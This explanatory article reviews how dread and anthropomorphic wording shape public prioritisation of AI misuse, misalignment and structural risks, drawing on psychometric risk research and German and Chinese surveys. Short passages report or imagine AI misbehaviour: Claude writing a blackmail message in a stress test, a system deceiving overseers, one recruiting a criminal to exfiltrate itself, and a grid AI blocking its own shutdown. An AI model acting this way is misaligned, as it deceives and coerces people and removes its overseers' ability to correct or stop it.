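# How dread and anthropomorphic framing shape which AI risks the public prioritizes

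## Three kinds of AI risk and what a frame is

Risk perception is the study of which dangers people notice, how much they worry about them, and which ones they want addressed first. Artificial intelligence (AI) is difficult to study this way because "AI risk" covers dangers that have little in common apart from the technology, such as a forged video of a politician, a program that deceives the engineers testing it, and the gradual loss of clerical jobs. A person may worry a great deal about one of these and very little about the others.

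People do not rank these dangers by expected harm alone, meaning the size of each harm multiplied by its probability. For most AI risks, nobody has reliable figures to calculate this. Researchers point to two other influences on the ranking. One is dread, the feeling that a hazard is catastrophic, frightening and beyond anyone's control. The other is anthropomorphic description, which is language that gives machines human capacities, such as saying that a chatbot "wants" something or a model "decides". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) summarises a common complaint that such language misleads the public about what AI systems can do and may skew policy priorities. Experiments and surveys are needed to test whether either influence really changes how people rank the risks.

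### Misuse, misalignment and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the three-way division of AI risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. At the time, most analysts sorted harms from AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last link in a causal chain, either the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They added a third kind of risk that comes from the situation in which everyone is acting.

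**Misuse risk** is the risk that people will deliberately use AI to hurt others. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of deepfakes, which are synthetic photos, videos or audio clips realistic enough to pass as real. Someone might use one to disrupt an election or trick people into handing over passwords.

**Structural risk** is harm that arises from how AI changes institutions, markets and power, with no single malicious person or faulty machine to blame. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find an enemy's missiles and submarines, a state that feared for its arsenal would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. War could then break out with every AI system working as its designers intended, and perhaps with no AI system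 used in the fighting. More familiar cases are job losses, monopoly and the erosion of privacy. Roughly, a risk is structural if the danger would stay about the same even if one person or machine behaved better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

**Misalignment risk** is harm from an AI system that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, including loss of human control. It is narrower than the 2019 category "accident", which also included a self-driving car misreading the road. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, splits the old category in two. If an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs repair, the paper counts that as a mistake. If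 a system gives its overseers confident answers that survive checking, although it has the information that they are wrong, the paper counts that as misalignment. The AI company Anthropic describes a more dramatic case in an article that Hou and colleagues used as reading material in their experiment. In an artificial stress test, Anthropic's model Claude produced a blackmail message threatening to reveal an executive's affair to his wife and superiors.

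Shah and colleagues define misalignment as harm that the system "knowingly" causes against its developer's intent. They acknowledge that they use "knowingly" very broadly, so that it covers even a learned bias. They summarize the difference between the two risks they care most about by saying that the user is the adversary in misuse and the AI is the adversary in misalignment. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, defines misalignment as AI systems acting in conflict with human goals or values, especially those of designers or users. This definition doesn't require the system to know anything, but it still describes the system as acting. Misalignment is hard to describe without making the machine sound somewhat like a person, which complicates measuring how such descriptions affect people's fear of it.

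The three kinds of risk overlap. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its brittle vision system. Investigators later established, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash involved a machine that failed to stop, a reckless but not malicious decision, and the market and career pressures behind that decision.

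The car example also applies to a chatbot or an autonomous software agent. A company might rush an agent's release to beat a rival and cut testing short, and the agent might then work around its users' instructions. The immediate cause of the harm is misalignment, but the competition that led to it is a structural cause. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks. One of these, "competitive dynamics", covers this situation, in which developers or states race each other and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts placed it among the five most severe. Misalignment can also be combined with misuse. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out a copy of itself.

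Official classifications come with the same warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are similar to the 2019 set, and notes that these categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. So when a pollster asks about "companies releasing unsafe AI", reasonable people could disagree about which kind of risk the answers belong to.

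The three kinds differ fairly clearly in who gets the blame. In an online debate titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's first author, remarked that people blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Misuse has a human villain and misalignment can seem to have a mechanical one, but structural risk makes a poor story because it has no villain.

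### Wording frames and emphasis frames

A frame here is a way of presenting a subject. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, separates frames in communication, the words and images a speaker chooses, from frames in thought, a person's own understanding of a situation. Experimenters can only give people frames in communication and look for changes in their frames in thought. Sociologists often use the term more broadly. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, frames are shared schemas of interpretation that pass between professionals, the media and the public.

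Frames in communication come in two types. A **wording frame** changes the language and keeps the content. An **emphasis frame** changes which content the reader sees. Hou and colleagues supply a pair of sentences for the first type:

- "AI is crafting content."
- "AI is being used to produce content."

An invented pair will do for the second:

- "AI systems may one day escape human control."
- "AI systems may put a great many people out of work."

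The two sentences in the second pair have much the same tone and grammar, but one describes misalignment and the other describes a structural risk.

Wording alone can change opinion substantially. Druckman reports that in the mid-1970s, 44 to 48 per cent of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22 per cent would "forbid" it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result, but when it was described as 400 people dying, 78 per cent preferred the gamble.

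**Anthropomorphic framing** means describing an AI system in words that attribute human capacities to it. To find and edit such language, Hou and colleagues looked for verbs that people strongly associate with human activity, such as "craft", "think" or "understand", or sentences that present the system as the one acting when it could have been described as a tool someone uses. The capacities they list include the senses, emotions, speech, thought, intention and independent action, with a last category for other cases, such as a model that "tidies up". Making a machine the subject of a sentence is not enough by itself, so "the model predicts the next token" counts as plain technical prose.

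Some anthropomorphic wording is easy to replace. In the sample texts of *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), a software system for juries named Judy has a "brain" in one version and a "CPU" in the other, and its algorithms either "digest" or "process" data. Researchers use such wording as well as journalists. The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) includes an objection by Kambhampati and colleagues to fellow researchers calling a model's intermediate computations its "thoughts".

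But changing the wording probably cannot leave the content entirely fixed. Arithmetic guarantees that 95 per cent employment means 5 per cent unemployment, but no comparable rule makes "thinks" and "processes" equivalent. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, notes that even logically equivalent phrasings can convey different information, because the choice of phrase reveals something about the speaker. A writer who says that a model "wants" something lets readers guess what the writer believes about models. The second of Hou and colleagues' two marks adds another complication. In their human-like text on recommendation systems, the software behind shopping and streaming suggestions, "smart engines" predict what you might like, while in the plain text *companies* use algorithms to do so. Replacing the machine as the actor means naming someone else, so the plain version also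 tells readers whom to hold responsible.

Emphasis frames have the opposite weakness. An article about runaway AI gives readers facts and arguments they may not have met before, so if they worry more afterwards, they may simply have learned something. Brugman reports that some communication scholars therefore find emphasis framing hard to distinguish from agenda setting, the media's power to steer attention towards certain topics. She says it is still worth studying because politicians and journalists seldom offer the public two equivalent phrasings but constantly choose which side of an issue to show. She cites a count in which about nine in ten frames in political framing experiments were emphasis frames.

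### Level and priority of concern

The **level** of concern is how worried people say they are about one risk, and the **priority** is which risk they put ahead of the others. Either can change without the other, and it is easy to measure one and mistakenly draw conclusions about the other.

In this example with invented numbers, people rate their worry about each kind of risk from 0 to 10, read one of two articles, and rate their worry again.

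| Average worry (invented) | Before | After article A | After article B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Structural risk | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Misalignment | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

Article A raises worry about each risk by one point and leaves their order unchanged. Article B adds less worry in total but moves misalignment from last place to first. A researcher who asked only about misalignment would see worry rise in both groups and might conclude that both articles had made it a higher public priority, which would be wrong for article A. The order can also change without anyone becoming more worried. For example, a third article that only reduced worry about misuse could move structural risk to first place.

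Real surveys show the gap between rating risks and choosing between them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten American adults call it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same of protecting workers. Those ratings don't show which of the two people would choose if they had to. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks both kinds of question. In it, 73 per cent are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but when they have to pick, 52 per cent worry more about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent more about autonomous AI agents. Quoting only the first figure would mislead readers about what Americans fear most.

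Experts' ratings also differ from their priorities. Saeri and colleagues' panel rated the severity of each risk and picked the three that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI came 20th of the 24 by severity and 8th by choice. This may be partly because experts rated severity only in their own fields, while everybody chose from the whole list. However, Alwin and Krosnick's *The measurement of values in surveys* compared ratings with rankings of personal values in a large American survey from 1980. The two methods put the values in a similar order for the group as a whole, though they gave different pictures of how individuals' preferences relate to one another. Ratings are therefore still evidence of priority, but the evidence is indirect, and it is weakest where most people rate everything near the top.

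Experts also have no agreed ranking of AI risks against which to judge the public's. Only 26.8 per cent of Saeri and colleagues' panel put the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, among their top three. The evidence also differs by kind of risk. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), criminal misuse has already caused many incidents, structural harms tend to accumulate over time, and the likelihood of catastrophe remains uncertain. People may therefore put misuse first because of its record of incidents, or misalignment first because of how bad the worst case could be.

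That leaves two questions that surveys and experiments can address. Does dread predict which AI risks people put first, or only how worried they are about AI in general? And does describing AI as a mind raise or lower concern about misalignment, misuse and structural risk? The effect of describing AI this way may well differ by risk. If people think a machine has intentions, they can easily blame it for misalignment, but in a case of misuse they could blame either the machine or the person who used it.

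## How researchers measure dread

To find out whether dread changes which risks people prioritize, researchers have to measure it separately from worry. If they only asked people how afraid they were, a link between fear and perceived risk would be unsurprising. Researchers who use the **psychometric model** avoid this problem, at least partly, by having people rate many hazards on qualities such as how fatal each one is and how much control people have over it. They then check which qualities correlate with high ratings of risk.

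The model dates from *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), for which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study as closely as they could with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013.

### From questionnaire to map

Both studies used the same 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, bicycles and food colouring. In 2013 some participants judged the risk of death from each one. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so 50 meant five times as risky. Other participants judged benefits in the same way. Everyone then said whether each item's current risk was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the item would have to be.

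Next, everyone rated all 30 items from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

- how voluntarily people take on the risk
- whether death or injury comes at once or later
- how precisely the people exposed know the risk
- how precisely science knows the risk
- how far skill or care can prevent death or serious injury
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once
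- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread at a gut level
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The researchers average the answers, which leaves nine numbers for each hazard. Many of the scales overlap. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein note that hazards people rate as voluntary also tend to get high ratings for being controllable and well known. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions that would account for such overlaps. Each scale has a "loading" on each dimension, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely the two move together.

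In the 2013 data, gut-level dread loaded at 0.90 on one dimension and catastrophic potential at 0.85. Uncontrollable, fatal and involuntary risks also scored high on it. Researchers call this dimension **dread**, which is confusingly also the name of one of the nine scales. The other dimension, **unknown risk**, combined newness, delayed effects and poor knowledge of the risk among scientists and the people exposed. Together, the two dimensions accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in the average ratings.

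In the 1978 results, the gut-dread and catastrophe scales loaded substantially on both dimensions, and involuntariness loaded almost entirely on unknown risk. The version most researchers now cite comes from later work, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987). Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues note in their 2018 review, *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, that some of those later studies also found a third dimension for the number of people exposed.

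The last step is to plot every hazard on a map, with dread on one axis and unknown risk on the other. Factor scores weight each scale by its loading, but simple averages are close enough to show the idea. The table averages five of Fox-Glassman and Weber's scales for dread (involuntary, uncontrollable, catastrophic, dreaded, fatal) and the other four for unknown risk. Higher numbers mean more dreaded or more unknown.

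| Hazard | Dread | Unknown | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 4.0 | 2.0 | 77 |
| Nuclear power | 5.6 | 3.7 | 64 |
| Smoking | 3.0 | 2.8 | 56 |
| Bicycles | 2.4 | 2.3 | 20 |
| Food colouring | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17 |

Nuclear power is the most dreaded item here, but participants rated handguns as riskier. Fox-Glassman and Weber's equation for perceived risk helps to explain why:

perceived risk = 35.3 + 4.36 × dread − 4.48 × unknown

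The two weights are nearly equal and have opposite signs, so a hazard seems riskier if people dread it and if they think its dangers are well known. This equation explained 60 per cent of the differences in average perceived risk between the 30 items. Smoking is among the items it predicts poorly. Smoking sits fairly close to bicycles on the map, but people rated it almost three times as risky, probably because they know how many smokers die.

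Slovic and colleagues put more weight on dread alone. In their data, the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier laypeople thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. In *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005) calculate that the two dimensions explained 50 to 61 per cent of the variation in laypeople's average risk judgments in one of Slovic's studies, but only about 4 per cent of the variation in experts' judgments, which followed expected deaths instead.

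The link with regulation has held up less well than the link with perceived risk. In 1978, people tended to want the largest risk reductions for the hazards they thought riskiest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants. In 2013, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. People rated handguns the riskiest hazard, but on average considered their current level of risk roughly acceptable. So even if dread makes an AI risk seem large, people may not want the government to do more about it.

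### Three AI scenarios on the map

Here are invented ratings for three scenarios. In the misalignment scenario, an AI system that manages a power grid deceives its operators and blocks their attempts to switch it off. In the misuse scenario, fraudsters use AI to clone people's voices and trick their relatives out of their savings. In the structural scenario, firms replace clerical workers with AI until a region has few office jobs left.

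| Invented rating, 1 to 7 | Misalignment: power grid | Misuse: voice fraud | Structural: job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Uncontrollable | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Dreaded | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Fatal | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| **Dread (average)** | **5.8** | **3.0** | **3.8** |
| Delayed | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Unknown to science | 5 | 2 | 4 |
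| New | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| **Unknown (average)** | **5.5** | **3.0** | **4.5** |

If dread alone determines perceived risk, people should rate misalignment as the riskiest, then job losses, then fraud. Fox-Glassman and Weber's equation gives a different order. Subtracting the unknown average from the dread average roughly approximates the equation, and gives 0.3 for misalignment, 0 for fraud and −0.7 for job losses. Misalignment is still narrowly first, but fraud moves ahead of job losses because people understand fraud better.

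A change in one rating could erase misalignment's narrow lead under the equation. If people rated the grid scenario 4 for gut-level dread instead of 6, its dread average would fall to 5.4 and fraud would move into first place. Misalignment's wide lead on dread alone comes mostly from the catastrophic and fatal scales. Someone who expects engineers to restore the power within an hour would give the scenario much lower ratings on both.

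The choice of scenario matters even more. Suppose the misuse scenario were a terrorist group that uses AI to make and release a deadly virus, and people gave it average ratings of 6.6 for dread and 3.8 for unknown risk. Misuse would then rank first by either method. The model therefore makes predictions only about particular scenarios, not about whether people generally fear misuse more than misalignment. If a survey compares a mild example of one kind of risk with an extreme example of another, that choice largely determines the result.

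The scales mostly measure how many people a hazard kills at once, how soon they die, and how often a mishap is fatal. Structural risks such as lost jobs, monopolies and weakened institutions therefore score low almost automatically, however much people care about them. A low predicted rank for structural risk may reflect the choice of questions more than the public's concerns.

The map also predicts how people will react to accidents. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to rate how far hypothetical accidents that each killed one or two people would serve as warnings of worse to come. These ratings correlated 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined. Slovic and colleagues use this to explain the reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody immediately but did great damage to the industry. In the invented example,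 misalignment scores highest on both dimensions, so a minor incident with a deceptive AI system could alarm people more than a costly wave of fraud.

### Feelings about risk and benefit

Dread is partly a feeling, and Slovic and others later argued that feelings shape judgments of risk more generally. According to their **affect heuristic**, people judge both the risk and the benefit of something by their overall good or bad feeling about it. Someone who likes a technology will tend to think it useful and safe, and someone who dislikes it will tend to think it useless and dangerous. Perceived risk therefore tends to fall as perceived benefit rises. There is little reason to expect this of actual risks and benefits, since people seldom put up with a dangerous technology unless it is also useful.

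In 2000 Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology, but not both. People who read that a technology had large benefits often judged its risks to be lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. The inverse relation between perceived risks and benefits also grew stronger when people had to answer quickly.

Fox-Glassman and Weber found practically no relationship between average perceived risk and average perceived benefit across their 30 items, and the 1978 study found the same. This is weaker evidence against the affect heuristic than it looks, because different people rated the risks and the benefits, so no one person's feeling about a technology could influence both ratings. But the inverse relation between risk and benefit isn't universal among individuals either. Slovic and colleagues describe a study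 that sorted people by how they judged a range of hazards, in which some people saw the most beneficial activities as the least risky, while others saw them as risky too.

If people have one general feeling about AI, the affect heuristic should mainly change how concerned they are, so enthusiasts should rate all three kinds of AI risk lower than sceptics do. It would change which risks they prioritize only if they felt differently about, say, autonomous systems than about the companies that sell them.

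### Does the map have the right dimensions?

Thirty hazards is a small number for a factor analysis. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) built the Basel Risk Norms, a much larger collection of 1,004 possible sources of risk. One sample of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the items were, and another of 2,360 people rated them on the nine scales. Each person saw only some of the items. A model using the nine scales predicted 81.8 per cent of the variation in average risk ratings, tested on items left out when fitting it.

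This result strongly supports the scales but gives weaker support to the map of dread and unknown risk. The main dimension was close to dread and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second dimension accounted for only slightly more variation than the third, fourth or fifth, and it didn't match unknown risk. The scales for newness and for how well people know a risk were related to the first dimension at least as strongly as to the second. Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist and long-standing critic of the model, had concluded from earlier studies that novelty has little influence on risk perception. This matters for AI because misalignment seems to differ from older dangers in large part by being new and poorly understood.

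When Hussain and colleagues supplemented the nine scales with data on the words people associate with each risk, they could predict 91 per cent of the variation. The added data seemed to reflect emotion and how familiar a word is, neither of which the scales fully capture.

*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined American perceptions of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, gut-level dread and fatality belonged to the dread dimension in all four cases, and the two knowledge scales always belonged to unknown risk. Lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension in two of the four cases. Leaving those two scales out of the invented AI table lowers the dread averages slightly, but misalignment still ranks first, job losses second and fraud third. Loss of control is central to how people describe misalignment, though, so if it is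 a separate concern, a single dread score could hide why people fear misalignment.

The scales may also miss concerns that researchers never thought to include. In *Perceived risk and tampering with nature*, Sjöberg (2000) asked about nuclear waste and a Chernobyl-type disaster. The belief that a technology tampers with nature predicted perceived risk much better than the standard scales, which added little or nothing once he included that belief. A questionnaire can also introduce concerns that people did not already have. Slovic and colleagues mention a survey with open-ended questions in which nobody raised the welfare of future generations, although people had shown concern about it when given a scale for it.

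Slovic and colleagues accept that there is no universal map of hazards. When researchers ask people directly how similar two hazards are, the groupings differ from those based on rating scales. People put homicide close to war and terrorism, for example, although the three have very different ratings. Voice fraud may likewise remind people of other fraud more than of other AI risks, and they may judge it accordingly.

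### Averages and individuals

The most persistent criticism is that the model describes average opinions well but individual opinions badly. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, estimates that it explains only around 20 per cent of the variance in unaveraged data. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* gives the same figure and calls the model's apparent success a statistical illusion created by averaging. Sjöberg adds that the many successful replications prove little, since nearly all repeated the same method.

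Slovic and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between average dread and average perceived risk across 30 hazards. When they took one hazard at a time and compared the 95 people who had rated it, the correlation between dread and perceived risk averaged only 0.19.

Dread explains differences between hazards' average risk ratings better than it explains differences between individuals' ratings. This is partly because individual ratings are noisy. People make careless mistakes, and some like extreme numbers while others avoid them, but averaging over many people cancels much of this out. Also, if almost everybody gives nuclear power a high rating for dread, then dread cannot explain why some people consider it riskier than others do, even if dread is why people in general consider it riskier than bicycles. Slovic and colleagues make this point in defence of the psychometric model, and add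 that the model was meant to explain why people treat some hazards differently from others. They accept losing information about individuals to get a steadier view of those differences.

Willis and colleagues extend this defence by arguing that the critics changed two things at once. The critics stopped averaging ratings, and they compared people instead of hazards. To separate the two changes, a researcher can test, one person at a time, whether a person's ratings explain which hazards that person finds riskier. In one of the few studies that had done this, from 1988, Kraus and Slovic found that seven qualities explained a median of 94 per cent of the variation in averaged risk judgments and a median of 69 per cent when they analysed each of 96 people separately. Studies that compared different people's views of the same hazard typically explained between 22 and 29 per cent.

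Willis and colleagues found in a study of environmental hazards that individual-level predictions were worse than averaged ones, but by much less than critics often report. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm*, a later study in Santiago, Chile, found that averaging and the comparison of hazards each raised the model's explanatory power by a similar amount. The critics were right that averaging inflates the model's explanatory power, but it accounts for only about half of the gap.

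The model does fairly well at explaining which AI risk a person puts first, since this involves comparing one person's judgments of different hazards. It does poorly at explaining why some people worry about AI more than others. The 69 per cent from 1988 is probably too high for real AI risks, because Kraus and Slovic's participants judged unnamed hazards from descriptions that listed the seven qualities, and had little other information. People thinking about AI can also draw on news stories, films and their own experience with chatbots.

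## What rating studies show about AI

Researchers who apply the psychometric model to AI have mostly kept its method, in which many people rate many items, but changed its scales. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 members of the German public (the abstract has 1,110) and 119 academic AI experts to judge 71 short statements about AI in ten years' time, such as "AI destroys many jobs", by how likely, risky, beneficial and welcome each development was. They did not ask about dread, control, newness or the other qualities that the original model uses to explain why some hazards seem riskier than others. Their results therefore show which AI scenarios people find riskiest, but readers can only guess at the reasons by comparing the scenarios.

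### The riskiest and safest scenarios

Each participant rated a random 15 of the 71 scenarios on six-point scales, which the researchers converted to run from −100 to +100. A panel company recruited the public sample to resemble the German population. The researchers found the experts through their own networks and by writing to authors and conference speakers. Nine of the experts described themselves as recognised authorities, and eleven claimed only basic knowledge.

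The public gave the highest risk ratings to criminals misusing AI (68.4), AI supervising people's private lives (67.1) and AI determining warfare (66.4). It considered a humorous AI the safest (−22.5), followed by AI creating valuable art (−11.2) and AI keeping elderly people company in conversation (−5.9). Experts also put criminal misuse first (77.8), followed by AI that "knows everything about me" (74.4) and warfare (72.0). Averaged over all 71 scenarios, experts saw less risk than the public (19.3 versus 34.7) and more benefit (15.3 versus −5.2).

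Participants rated the risk to themselves personally. Brauner and colleagues also asked about risk to society, but dropped those answers because they were almost the same. People may not have separated the two. The public rated AI destroying many jobs at 48.7 but a threat to "my professional future" at only 15.1, although both ratings were supposed to describe personal risk. Some of that gap could come from the fifth of the sample who had retired.

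The study did not sort its scenarios into misuse, misalignment and structural risk, but several fit one of the three fairly well.

| Scenario | Closest kind of risk | Public: risk (rank of 71) | Experts: risk (rank of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | Misuse | 68.4 (1st) | 77.8 (1st) |
| AI determines warfare | Could be any of the three | 66.4 (3rd) | 72.0 (3rd) |
| Humans can no longer control AI | Misalignment | 57.2 (8th) | 43.9 (18th) |
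| AI destroys many jobs | Structural | 48.7 (18th) | 46.4 (16th) |
| AI divides society | Structural | 46.7 (20th) | 58.3 (10th) |
| AI destroys humanity | Misalignment | 42.3 (28th) | 30.7 (23rd) |
| AI considers humans a threat | Misalignment | 39.3 (33rd) | 23.3 (35th) |
| AI favours certain groups | Structural | 38.2 (joint 35th) | 62.3 (7th) |

The public rates the three misalignment scenarios very differently. Loss of control ranks 8th, while an AI that sees humans as a threat ranks 33rd, behind AI making loan decisions. Depending on which of these scenarios someone quoted, they could argue that Germans fear misalignment more than job losses or less.

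Of the scenarios in the table, experts and the public differed most over AI that favours certain groups. Experts rated it 24 points riskier than the public did, though they rated most scenarios less risky. They also thought it much more likely (66.7 against 13.0). The public thought loss of control was somewhat likely within ten years (18.1), while experts thought it unlikely (−24.2).

These rankings are rough because each person saw only 15 scenarios, so only about 230 members of the public and 25 experts rated each one. Judging by the spread of the answers, the margin of error is about 7 points either way for a typical public average and about 25 for an expert average. The public's 8.5-point gap between loss of control and job losses could be due to chance, and only very large gaps between expert averages are meaningful.

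The public's risk rating for the destruction of humanity is surprisingly low at 42.3, about the same as for AI deciding who gets an important loan (42.1) and well below AI making decisions about hiring and firing (58.0). Human extinction would score the maximum on the psychometric scales for catastrophe and fatality, so if dread alone determined perceived risk, it should rank near the top. Participants rated it unlikely (−19.8), which may explain the low risk rating. They may also have answered without much thought. The median participant finished the survey in under ten minutes, and Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that such short scenarios capture emotional reactions more than careful weighing.

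The public did worry about AI with authority over people. Administering justice came fourth (64.6), making political decisions fifth (62.8) and hiring and firing seventh. None of these scenarios involves AI malfunctioning or disobeying. Even in medicine, which people tend to view favourably, the public rated AI that decides on treatments at 45.9, compared with 20.9 for AI that carries out diagnoses.

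The list also includes scenarios in which AI has something like a mind. The public rated an AI with its own consciousness at 51.0, ranking it 12th, while experts rated it at 27.4. Even AI that acts according to moral concepts scored 34.0 with the public, almost exactly the average for all scenarios, while experts gave it 5.6. These scenarios change what AI is as well as the words used for it, so they cannot show the effect of anthropomorphic wording alone.

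### How people weigh risk against benefit

Brauner and colleagues used regression, a method for estimating how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome, to see how perceived risk and benefit combine into an overall view of a scenario. For the public's average ratings, the result is:

value = 1.4 − 0.50 × risk + 0.71 × benefit

Two scenarios with almost identical risk ratings show how perceived benefit affects value. The public rated AI that decides on medical treatments 45.9 for risk and 5.8 for benefit, so the equation predicts a value of about −18. They rated AI that "knows my secrets" 46.0 for risk and −35.4 for benefit, which gives a predicted value of about −47. The actual values were −15.1 and −45.7. People rated the second scenario about three times as negatively because they saw no use in it. Across all 71 scenarios, the equation accounts for 96 per cent of the variation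 in average value.

In the 2025 paper, experts give risk less weight than the public does when the researchers compare people, but almost the same weight when they compare scenarios. The abstract emphasises the first result, which comes from averaging each person's answers over the scenarios they saw. On that comparison, benefit counts about twice as much as risk for the public (weights of 0.70 and −0.36) and about three times as much for experts (0.62 and −0.20). An expert who finds AI risky in general is not much more negative about it than other experts. But experts as a group rate riskier scenarios lower about as heavily as the public does (risk weights of −0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public). The comparison of scenarios is more relevant to priorities, because setting a priority means choosing between dangers.

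Perceived risk and benefit were also negatively correlated, as the affect heuristic predicts. The correlation was −0.52 across the public's average ratings of the scenarios and −0.64 across individuals. Unlike in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, the same people rated both risk and benefit, so a general feeling about AI could have influenced both answers. The choice of scenarios probably explains part of the correlation too, because people hardly need a general feeling about AI to rate "AI improves our health" as useful and safe and "AI destroys humanity" as useless and risky.

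In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier analysis of the same German sample, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) found that older people and those less comfortable with technology saw AI as riskier. However, age and gender together explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in perceived risk between individuals.

### Germany and China

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used the same 71 scenarios to compare 52 people from Germany with 60 from China. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts. Most were in their twenties, and most had a university degree.

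| Average over all scenarios | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 22.2 | 11.9 |
| Risk | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Benefit | 7.1 | 21.5 |
| Value | −11.9 | 19.7 |

The two samples' ratings of risk, benefit and value differed by a statistically significant amount, but their ratings of likelihood did not. The Chinese participants gave risk and benefit about equal weight in their overall judgment (−0.46 and 0.48), whereas the Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk (0.72 and −0.34). Even when both samples considered a scenario equally risky and useful, the Chinese participants tended to value it more highly. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in government may explain some of this, but they didn't measure it.

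Average risk ratings differ clearly between Germany and China, but the difference may reflect who answered as much as nationality. The young Germans in this study rated the risk at 18.4 on average, while the representative German sample rated it at 34.7. That gap is about as large as the one between Germany and China.

Results for single scenarios are too noisy to use, as the researchers warn, because only about a dozen people in each country rated each scenario. The risk of losing control of AI scored 70.4 in Germany and 6.7 in China, but this gap reflects the small samples more than a cultural difference over misalignment. The same small German group gave the destruction of humanity a risk of −20.8, against 42.3 in the representative sample, and gave AI that increases social justice 83.3, the highest risk rating of all.

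### AI that advises and AI that decides

In *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) tested directly whether the amount of authority people give an AI system changes how threatening it seems. They surveyed 891 members of a German online panel in autumn 2019. Each participant considered AI in one of three areas: granting loans, recruiting staff or treating patients. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how threatening it would be for AI to do each of these: recognise something, predict how it will develop, recommend an action and decide on one.

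| Average threat, 1 to 5 | Loans | Recruitment | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends the action | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| AI decides on the action | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

In medicine, lending and recruitment, people found AI most threatening when it made decisions. The difference was largest in medicine, where people were fairly relaxed about AI that recommends a treatment, but AI that decides on one worried them almost as much as AI that decides on loans. More independent AI was not always more threatening, though. In recruitment, people found it more threatening for AI to predict an applicant's performance (3.8) than to recommend whom to hire (3.2), perhaps because a prediction about a person feels like a judgment on them.

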